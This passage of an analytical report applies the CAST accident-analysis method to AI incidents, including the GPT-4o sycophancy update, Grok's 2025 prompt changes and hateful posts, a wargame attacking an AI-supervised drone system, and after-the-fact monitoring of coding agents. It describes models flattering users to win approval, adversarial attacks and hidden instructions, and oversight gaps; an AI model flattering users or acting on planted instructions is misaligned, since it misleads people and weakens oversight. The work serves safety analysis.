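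Carlucci and colleagues come closest to the organizational questions in CAST. Their June 2026 study is about a coding agent that an AI developer uses internally. Its control structure has three controllers above the company's code: a safety and security oversight function, a software engineer, and the agent. One unsafe control action is stopping the agent only after it has produced something harmful, which could happen because approval takes too long or a warning is stuck in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it has finished, so a warning may arrive when the code is already in use.

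The team also applied two related methods. They used the first, *Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis*, to analyze who controls what in developers' published safety frameworks. The frameworks named no person or team to carry out four control actions, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict the AI. They named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could cut it back. The second, the *Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, is a way to study how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard. For example, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code may check only that the two agree.

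The team studied a composite developer that they built from public documents. Without operational data, they could not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice, and they chose not to rank the hazards. They used a language model to suggest scenarios and say this may have skewed which ones they selected. They also note that a role missing from the public documents may exist inside the company.

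If a developer kept STPA diagrams like those *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* calls for, it could start a later CAST analysis with part of the control structure already drawn.

### The search for a CAST of a chatbot or agent

A limited search found no complete CAST of a chatbot or agent incident. The search did not cover preprints or the full program of the 2026 STAMP workshop, so it may have missed one. One talk from that workshop involves an agent, but it is about possible attacks, not a loss that has already occurred.

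Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe an exercise about a hypothetical military base where drones patrol and one person supervises them through an AI agent. A defending team used STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, to anticipate attacks and choose countermeasures. An attacking team, which had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified form of STPA-Sec.

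The attackers identified 21 possible attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. In one, the attackers created ambiguous signals to draw a drone away from the real threat, and the defenders had no countermeasure. The outcome of some attacks, such as wearing printed patterns that confuse the drones' image recognition, could not be determined without physical tests.

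Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. The exercise also provides a rare count of what an analysis can miss. Both teams used system theory but produced different lists. Two analysts applying CAST to the same incident could differ similarly, although they would at least be explaining the same loss.

### The critique in *Unsafe at any AUC*

Kroll and colleagues argue that a good AUC ("area under the curve", a common measure of how well a model tells cases apart) does not make the system around the model safe. They also argue that AI developers neglect what Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle and other disasters showed about incentives, haste and suppressed bad news. They have doubts about STAMP but consider it a promising way to apply those lessons.

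They worry most that people will assume a system is safe because its diagram is tidy. Every model leaves things out, and an analysis is valid only for what its model includes. Adding detail can make the mistake more likely, because an analysis that looks thorough is more reassuring. CAST is less prone to this problem than STPA, since nobody would call a system safe just after a loss. With CAST, the risk comes later, if a company carries out every recommendation and assumes that nothing else was wrong.

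Kroll and colleagues also ask whether describing social harms in engineering terms narrows what counts as harm. In the analysis of Incident 124, for example, the study began with unequal treatment of Black patients but defined the loss as "loss of life/injury", and neither the hazard nor the safety constraint mentions race. Under that definition, unequal treatment would not count as a loss in its own right, even though two of the recommendations address it.

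A third doubt is whether STAMP's tools need to change for systems that learn from examples instead of following written rules. Carlucci and colleagues offer some evidence on this, though they did not try CAST. They could use STPA almost unchanged, but had to adapt the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which assumes that technology behaves consistently.

STAMP's defenders have partial answers, though not direct replies to this paper. An older objection is that extra controls add complexity and may therefore add risk. Leveson responds that a control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and check it against that model, and Kroll and colleagues accept this. Redesigning the system to remove a hazard can reduce both risk and complexity. As for tidy diagrams, Barrett and colleagues concede that no method can guarantee finding every hazard. Carlucci and colleagues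 offer the defense that others can inspect an analyst's judgments, but this works only if someone outside the project does so.

Stakeholders decide what counts as a loss, so an analyst can list social harms such as discrimination alongside injury. This leaves open who counts as a stakeholder. Kroll and colleagues want public discussion of which losses matter. In the diagram for Incident 124, the patients are at the bottom, as the people whom the model and the doctors enroll or release.

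## A developer's own review: the GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. AI researchers call this *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a much longer review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. The software engineer Simon Willison found the first post thin but compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

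The May review describes how OpenAI trained the update, tested it and decided to release it, so an outsider can attempt all five parts of CAST. OpenAI did not use CAST, and the analysis below is a reconstruction from public records.

### The events and the loss

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
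| April 26 and 27 | Staff monitor early use and decide by Sunday that the behavior is unacceptable |
| Late on April 27 | OpenAI edits the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Chief executive Sam Altman announces that free users have the earlier version back and paying users will follow |

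Users noticed the change faster than the company did. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that users complained right away. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

The loss is harder to name because OpenAI's posts identify nobody who came to harm. They describe replies that validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and add that such replies can raise safety concerns. In CAST's terms, this mostly describes a hazard. The loss an analyst can document from the posts is several days of insincere advice from a product people trusted. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more alarming reports, including one in which ChatGPT praised a user who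 had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. These reports do not establish what the users did next. Injuries that families attribute to months of conversation are a separate loss that needs its own evidence.

The hazard is that ChatGPT puts the user's approval ahead of the truth or the user's interests. OpenAI had already written the matching constraint into its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to the passage Fortune quotes, the assistant exists to help users and not to "flatter them or agree with them all the time". A further constraint is that OpenAI must notice and stop sycophancy once it has appeared in ChatGPT.

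The events raise the questions of why none of OpenAI's tests revealed something that users saw within hours, whether anyone inside the company saw it too, and, if so, what they had the authority to do.

### How the combined changes produced flattery

OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4o includes *reinforcement learning*, in which OpenAI rates the model's replies using a set of *reward signals* and makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether a reply is correct, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and popular with users. The result also depends on the signals' relative weights.

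The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of *memory*, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory made the effects worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

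OpenAI has not published the signals' weights, but invented numbers show how changing them could have this effect. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into the cereal café. A frank reply scores 8 out of 10 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, and a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, at 7.6 to 5.4. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, at 7 to 6. The order reverses once user approval has more than 37.5% of the weight, although neither signal has changed what it measures.

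Control was lost here although no component broke, as with the rental cars on the Washington ferries. As far as the posts show, the buttons recorded what users clicked, the training favored the replies with the highest total reward, and the tests measured what they were designed to measure. The flaw was in how these parts combined. OpenAI describes no limit on how far user approval could outweigh the opposing signal, and no measurement that would have shown this happening.

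The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt, which told the model to match the user's "vibe". Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin attributed unintended effects to the prompt used at launch. The May review mentions the prompt only as part of the fix. If the prompt did contribute, OpenAI's two control structures each contain an unsafe control action, the rewards in development and the prompt in operation.

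### What each group knew

The **training team** was responsible for making the model behave as the Model Spec required. It had reason to think that the thumbs data would help, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI had also released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, each combining many small adjustments, so the April update must have looked like routine work. The team lacked a running measure of sycophancy, so it could see that the new mix of rewards produced higher-scoring replies but not that some of those scores were due to flattery.

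The evaluators ran two main kinds of automated test, *offline evaluations* and safety tests. Offline evaluations score a model on prepared questions, which here covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had a written safety constraint but no feedback on whether the model met it.

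The evaluators were looking for malicious use, which helps explain this gap. A test can check whether the model refuses a malicious request, but the person most exposed to sycophancy is an ordinary user who is pleased with the answer. OpenAI explains that deeply personal advice had become much more common within a year and had not been a primary focus. But a test for sycophancy was feasible at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and that OpenAI was already working on its own.

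OpenAI's **expert testers** talked to the model at length before launch, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behavior felt slightly off. According to the May review, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Times account differs. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found the model off. The article describes the model as too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

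It matters which account is right. If the testers had only a vague unease, OpenAI needed better ways to turn impressions into evidence. If they had identified the problem by name, the people deciding on the launch either did not receive that feedback or gave it too little weight. In either case, the testers could advise on the release but not stop it. The accounts may be partly compatible, because OpenAI acknowledges that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". An investigator with access to the company would read the Slack channel and check the dates.

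An *A/B test* compares two versions of a product by giving them to different users. In OpenAI's test, a small group of users received the new version before everyone else. They had no say over the release and no duty to look for hazards, so they were hardly controllers. OpenAI recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between pairs of replies, and how much they used ChatGPT. Someone who asks for an opinion and gets warm encouragement has little reason to click thumbs-down. The users were rating single replies, and OpenAI concedes in its April post that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

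The people who made the **launch decision** were responsible for weighing this evidence. The offline evaluations looked good, users in the A/B test liked the new version, and a few experts had misgivings that they could not, or at least did not, express as a measurement. The decision-makers also expected a fairly subtle change. Delaying the update would have meant overruling several favorable results because of the experts' impressions. They released it, and OpenAI gives the positive signals from users as the reason.

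Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the vibe checks. An analyst using CAST would also ask what would have led the same people to decide differently. They would have needed to know that the tests could not detect the problem the experts were sensing. They also had no rule for what to do when test results and expert judgment conflicted.

### Flaws that no single group accounts for

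User approval was a reward during training, most of what the A/B test measured, and the stated reason for the launch. The favorable results were therefore much less independent of each other than they looked. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattery, a test that measures approval will show an improvement. The test could still have caught a version that users found unhelpful, but more participants or a longer trial would not have made it good at detecting flattery that people enjoy.

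OpenAI's researchers were also studying *mirroring*, in which a model copies the user's manner or views, and emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work had not produced a test for the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and MIT that began in the fall of 2024, with a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long trial with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This finding does not show that heavy use caused the bad outcomes, but it was a reason to be careful about treating more use as a sign of a better model.

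Staff concerns went back even further, to 2020, when Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested an earlier model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI's explanation that personal use had grown quickly may also be true.

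Users also had too little information. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave few details. Someone whose business plan suddenly received praise on April 25 could not easily tell that the praise came from a change in the model.

### Testing the remedies

The table compares the main flaws with the remedies in OpenAI's two posts.

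| Flaw | OpenAI's remedy | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| User approval could outweigh the primary reward signal | Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback | People can be satisfied with a flatterer for a long time |
| No launch test for sycophancy | Add one | Which score would block a launch |
| Experts could not stop a release | Treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking, even on qualitative evidence | Who can block, and whether management can overrule them |
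| A/B tests measured mainly approval | Improve the tests and sometimes add an opt-in trial | What the new tests measure besides approval |
| Users did not know what had changed | Announce updates and list known limitations | Whether to notify people who had already received bad advice |

The change to launch approval is the most valuable of these because it affects how OpenAI decides whether to release a model, not only how it handles one kind of behavior. OpenAI committed to blocking a launch on expert judgment even when A/B tests look good, so a problem that nobody can measure yet could still stop a release. This depends on someone being willing to block a launch when a delay is expensive. The sycophancy test is easier to verify but narrower. It would probably have caught the April update but might miss the next unwanted trait.

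Other measures do less to enforce the constraint. OpenAI promised more ways for users to shape ChatGPT's behavior, including a choice of personalities. That helps people who dislike flattery, but those who want constant agreement can choose more of it.

The posts don't name anyone responsible for the remedies or set any deadlines. According to a Georgetown Law brief, by July 2025 OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Georgetown Law also asked what threshold a model had to meet before release and how the April update had performed against it.

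OpenAI restored an earlier version quickly, and this part of its control structure worked better than the rest. The system prompt edit was a sensible temporary measure, since it took effect much sooner than a full rollback. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, a March update known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman had written publicly that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A Wall Street Journal article republished in To Vima also describes the restored model as still sycophantic. In its posts, OpenAI presents the rollback as a return to more balanced behavior. An analyst who relied on them alone would conclude that the hazard ended on April 29, when it had only become less severe.

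### What the review leaves out

The May review covers OpenAI's training and testing in detail but contains almost nothing about management. It uses "we" for everyone from the engineers to the people who approved the launch, and it does not mention growth targets or competitors. A company has legal and commercial reasons to omit these details, and an outside analyst cannot force it to disclose them.

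Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported in the New York Times that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure by April 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. OpenAI's staff had produced many candidate versions and given a handful of them to some users. According to four employees, the version OpenAI released, HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. The article does not establish who made the final decision.

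*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that traces the problem further back. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website that ranks models by such choices. Engineers kept using the method in later updates even though some staff warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. OpenAI therefore added the thumbs signal to a model it had already trained to win approval, which may help explain why the March version was sycophantic too.

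These accounts rely largely on unnamed employees, some of whom may have lost internal arguments. But they agree with OpenAI's account of the launch on the main point, that favorable user data outweighed the testers' doubts. They also change the recommendations. Adding a sycophancy test makes sense on either account, but if managers judge a model by how often people return to it, the pressure toward agreeable models will continue, and someone has to limit it.

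In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less agreeable, then restored the old model for paying subscribers after many complained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. The Journal had reported an earlier "code orange" in the spring, over sycophancy. In December, Altman asked staff in another memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

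Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, takes the December memo to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if that led to more sycophancy. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, and the company said it had adjusted its training to keep feedback signals from becoming too powerful. Without the weights and the test results, outsiders cannot tell whether those controls were strong enough. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that one reason was that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

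Legal action may eventually produce the missing records. In early 2026, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users, according to the Journal article in To Vima. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12 for records on sycophancy and user retention. Such documents could show what targets managers set before the April launch and who read the testers' objections.

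Eight states then sued on October 14. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it for longer, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The suits concern the product in general, and no court has yet ruled on the claim. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the April update is some evidence that it did not want flattery that obvious. Managers may still have accepted milder flattery because usage was rising, and the subpoenaed retention records could help show whether they did.

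## Company statements and published prompts: Grok in 2025

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it privately or bring it into a public conversation on the social network X by tagging @grok. By the spring of 2025 xAI also owned X, so one company trained the model, wrote its system prompt and ran the site where its public replies appeared. Grok misbehaved three times that year, each time after a change to its instructions.

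xAI published nothing as long as OpenAI's sycophancy review. An outside analyst has some short statements, posts by staff and, from May onward, prompts that xAI put on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The analysis below is a reconstruction from those public records, and it can explain very little about xAI's management.

### Three changes to Grok's instructions

In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X. The reasoning it displayed included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed the line was real. According to Fortune (2025), he said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, and xAI removed it once people complained.

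On May 14, the bot on X started replying to questions about baseball, dogs and business software by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that courts and experts reject. In a statement posted the next day and reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Platformer reports that the behavior stopped within hours and that xAI was silent for more than a day.

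A much worse failure began late on July 7, when xAI updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that prepares what the model receives. The update added a block of old instructions to the prompt. The next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, recommended Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI turned the bot off on X that afternoon. In its apology, the company blamed "deprecated code", meaning code that developers have marked for removal (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

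The losses range from a censored answer in February to hateful posts in July. In each case, the hazard is that Grok runs on instructions that make it mislead or abuse people. The resulting constraint is that xAI must check the effects of any text before it reaches the model as an instruction. If a bad instruction gets through, xAI must notice it and withdraw it quickly.

### Managing changes to a prompt

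A prompt edit is a control action that reaches every user at once and can affect the very next reply, which also makes it the handiest tool for repairs. OpenAI used one as a stopgap against ChatGPT's flattery, and xAI did something similar in February, after Grok had named Musk and Trump as deserving the death penalty. Futurism's *Get Grokked* found a new line in the prompt telling Grok that, as an AI, it was not allowed to make that choice. Companies have good reason to keep such edits easy, but the February and May incidents show that easy edits can also do harm.

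Engineers who run large websites ask a standard set of questions about any change to a live system. The public answers to these questions for Grok contain little detail.

| Question | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed? | A line in the system prompt | The prompt of the bot on X | Code that added old instructions to the bot's prompt |
| Who could change it? | One employee, without asking | Someone xAI has not named | xAI has not said |
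| Who reviewed it? | Reviewers missed it | Someone went around the review | xAI has not said |
| What did xAI test first? | No known test | No known test | Unclear whether its standard tests covered the update |
| Who noticed? | Users | Users | Users and xAI staff |
| How fast did it end? | Soon after users complained | Within hours | After about 16 hours, when xAI turned the bot off |

### Why one person could make the change

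Babuschkin attributed the February line to a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". In another post, which Reason (2025) reproduces, he wished the employee had asked before pushing the change. xAI mentioned no individual in its May statement, but it promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, which implies that an employee had done so.

These explanations may well be accurate. A reviewer is unlikely to have read and approved an instruction that made Grok answer baseball questions with South African politics. But even if the explanations are accurate, an analyst using CAST still has to ask why one person could change what Grok told everyone.

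xAI's review did not stop the prompt changes in February or May. eWeek reports Babuschkin's comment that code reviewers had missed the February change. In May, xAI acknowledged that someone had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes". If an employee could get around the review, it was a rule for staff and not a technical barrier. Culture is an even weaker control, because new employees need time to absorb it and xAI had apparently already given at least one of them access.

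An analyst would also ask why the edit seemed like a good idea. Babuschkin said the employee who made the February edit had seen negative posts on X and thought the line would help. Musk owned the company and had promoted Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning, so an employee could have concluded, without any order, that shielding him was welcome. The May edit also concerned a topic Musk had promoted. This does not show that Musk asked for either edit. Babuschkin denied that Musk asked for the February one, and xAI has not published who made the May edit or why.

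It is more revealing to ask what xAI changed between the two incidents. According to Fortune, Babuschkin took the February reversal as a sign that the system was working, since users could see the prompt and had objected, and xAI had fixed it. Someone who believed that would see little need for a barrier before release. Renée DiResta, who pointed out in May that xAI was blaming an unapproved change for the second time, calls for audit trails. xAI may keep a record of who edits prompts, and its investigators presumably looked at one, but nobody outside the company has seen it.

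### What the May remedies left open

xAI announced three measures on May 15. It would publish Grok's prompts and invite comments on every change, add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The July update went live less than eight weeks later.

Because xAI published Grok's prompts, users could see an edit it made over the July 4 weekend. The new lines told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that are well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on July 8 that users who read these lines accused xAI of tilting the bot to the right. xAI had made the edit openly and on purpose, after Musk had promised for weeks to overhaul Grok. A required review stops such an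 edit only if the reviewers have the authority to refuse a change that the owner wants.

The instructions xAI later blamed reached the model through an update to the software that assembles the prompt. The update added old lines without anyone having to edit the published prompt, so comparing successive versions of the prompt file would not have revealed them. xAI has not disclosed whether anyone reviewed the code or, if so, whether the reviewer knew it could add instructions.

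In its July statement, xAI described extensive tests that it runs before connecting a new model to the bot, including trials of the prompt with the kinds of people who use X. It did not make clear whether it runs the same tests after a code update. If it doesn't, an update could give the bot a prompt that xAI has not tested.

The monitoring team is the hardest remedy to judge. According to xAI, the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, staff noticed bad replies the next morning, and the company turned the bot off at 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. In a statement that day, quoted by CBS News, xAI said it was working to remove the posts. Perhaps few bad replies appeared overnight, or the monitors saw them and had no authority to act. An investigator would ask who was on duty, what they saw and who was allowed to turn the bot off.

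xAI deserves credit for how it explained July. It gave times, quoted the added instructions and described *ablations*, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system to see which one causes an effect. They traced the behavior to three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone and context of a post, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, also reports the 16-hour duration. xAI said it had deleted the old text, rebuilt the system and replayed simulated versions of the threads that had set Grok off. It also reported new monitoring and pre-release checks, without describing them.

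A stronger design would control the complete text that the model receives, whichever file or program it comes from. Software would block any change to that text until a second person approved it. Tests would run the assembled prompt with hostile threads from X, and each new version would first apply to a small share of replies. The system would also record the exact text behind each reply. These controls would slow emergency repairs, which matter when a bot is already doing harm. To reduce the delay, staff on duty could restore the previous version or turn off the bot without a second person's approval, but any new wording, however urgent, would still need it.

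### What published prompts can prove

xAI joined Anthropic as one of the few major AI companies that publish their prompts (*xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*). GitHub keeps old versions of the prompts, so an analyst can see what xAI published and when the wording changed.

Published prompts can also show what a company knew. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a new model, sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before answering a controversial question. The Decoder reports that xAI described mirroring Musk as undesirable in the published prompt and promised to fix the model. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site and a weak source, quotes the same promise in November: "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". This is rare evidence of a developer's process model. xAI's staff knew about the tendency, believed it came from the model, and were using the prompt to limit it until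 they could fix the model.

A published prompt does not show that the bot received that text and nothing else. Willison guessed on July 10 that the two lines from the holiday weekend had caused the antisemitic posts. It was a sensible reading of the public record, but two days later xAI blamed different lines. Willison then found that the wording about offending people had never appeared in the published history, and urged xAI to publish prompts automatically whenever it deploys them, because the manual process was inadequate. (Some of the old block was familiar. Both it and the prompt published in May told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical".)

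The holiday edits may still have contributed. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi relays an observation that xAI had made a much larger edit two days earlier, removing instructions for Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results. xAI's explanation does not cover that edit.

When someone tags @grok, the model's input includes the posts in the thread, which no published prompt contains. By xAI's account, the old lines made Grok give more weight to matching earlier posts than to answering responsibly, so it reinforced hate speech already in the thread. An instruction to match a post's tone can therefore look harmless in the prompt but lead to hateful replies when the post is hateful. Many of the replies followed posts by a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg. CBS News reports that Grok several times posted that it had misidentified the person and then carried on, sometimes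 in the same conversation. Thezvi adds that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show the model's full input.

How much the model's training contributed is disputed. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt edit was enough to explain the behavior, because other models can't be pushed into racism so easily. Thezvi agreed, and suspected that xAI had also fine-tuned the model (trained it further on selected examples). But early reports indicated that only the public bot misbehaved, and xAI said that none of its other Grok services were affected. If both used the same model, a change in training alone should have shown up in the private chatbot too.

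The most plausible explanation is that the old lines triggered the behavior and the model did little to counteract them. xAI described the update as independent of the underlying language model. That is true of what changed on July 7, but the model could still have contributed. Musk's explanation, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", also describes a trait of the model.

Tests of Grok's answers give some idea of how much prompts affect them. The New York Times put the same questions to different versions of Grok. The Decoder reports that by July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, mostly on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. In April, other tests had found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt was unchanged.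 In *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), The Decoder infers that xAI may have had other means of steering the model, such as fine-tuning. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about those other means.

404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes prompts for therapist, romantic anime character and conspiracy theorist personas, which Grok's website had revealed by accident. On GitHub, xAI says its prompt collection covers the chat assistant and the bot on X, but doesn't mention personas.

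Grok's own statements cannot fill these gaps. Its replies to users in May included the claim that a "rogue employee" had tampered with its prompt, but a model has no special access to information about how its company works, and the replies may have repeated what people were posting. The February instruction became solid evidence only when Babuschkin confirmed it.

### The praise for Musk in November

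In November 2025, Grok's replies on X described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. The episode resembles the earlier ones, but no known prompt change explains it. xAI had updated the published prompts three days before The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* appeared, but the new text should have had the opposite effect, because it instructed Grok not to base its answers on beliefs stated by Musk or xAI. When the reporter asked the private chatbot to compare Musk and James, it answered that James had the better physique.

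Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users provoked bad outputs on purpose. Some users surely did, once the joke had spread. But Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that many of the questions were straightforward and that the praise began around the time of an update to Grok 4.1. Know Your Meme's *Grok 4.1 Glazing Elon Musk* links to a report that this model was more sycophantic than the previous one. The new model is a plausible cause, but it would not by itself explain why the private chatbot answered differently, at least on the one question the reporter tried. An unpublished instruction for the public bot would explain the difference, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

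On the current record, the November episode does not belong with the prompt incidents, and an analyst should list its cause as unknown. Some of the bot's original replies disappeared from X within days, and when Engadget asked xAI why, the company answered "Legacy Media Lies". Outsiders can no longer collect all of the replies, so the analyst should ask xAI for them, along with the full text the bot received and the version of the model behind it.

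## A tribunal's findings: the Air Canada chatbot and the refund policy

In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on wrong advice from the chatbot on its website. Rivers (2024), the tribunal member who decided the case, published the reasons as *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149. They are better evidence than xAI's statements about Grok in one respect, because each side could dispute the other's claims. But the tribunal needed only enough evidence to settle a claim for $880 (all amounts are in Canadian dollars), and it held no oral hearing. The analysis below reconstructs Air Canada's controls from public records.

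### The booking and the claim

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died or is dying. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could still get the reduced fare by submitting a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on Air Canada's site, where the policy excluded requests made after travel.

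Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an agent quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 for each flight. There is no evidence that the two discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt then bought a one-way ticket from Vancouver to Toronto for $794.98 and, on November 16, a ticket back for $845.38. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on November 17, well within the 90 days. CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability* reports that the airline refused, saying passengers had to apply before the trip.

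Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground. Rivers treated the claim as one of *negligent misrepresentation*, which has five elements: the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, the customer reasonably relied on the statement, and the customer lost money as a result. The tribunal found that each element was more likely than not met. It accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice at full price.

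Air Canada argued that the correct information was available elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. Air Canada cited its contract terms but did not supply a copy. It also argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this "in effect" suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and he called it "a remarkable submission".

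That paraphrase has become the best-known part of the case. Lawyers' summaries, including Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), present the separate-entity claim as the airline's own assertion. An analyst should be careful with it, because an employee represented Air Canada before the tribunal, and an argument made when defending against a small claim is weak evidence of what the people who ran the chatbot believed about their responsibilities.

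The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages calculation contains two small addition errors. The ticket prices listed in the decision add up to $10 more than its stated total, and the reduced fare for the outbound flight should be $10 lower. With both corrected, the damages would have been $670.88.

### What is known about the chatbot

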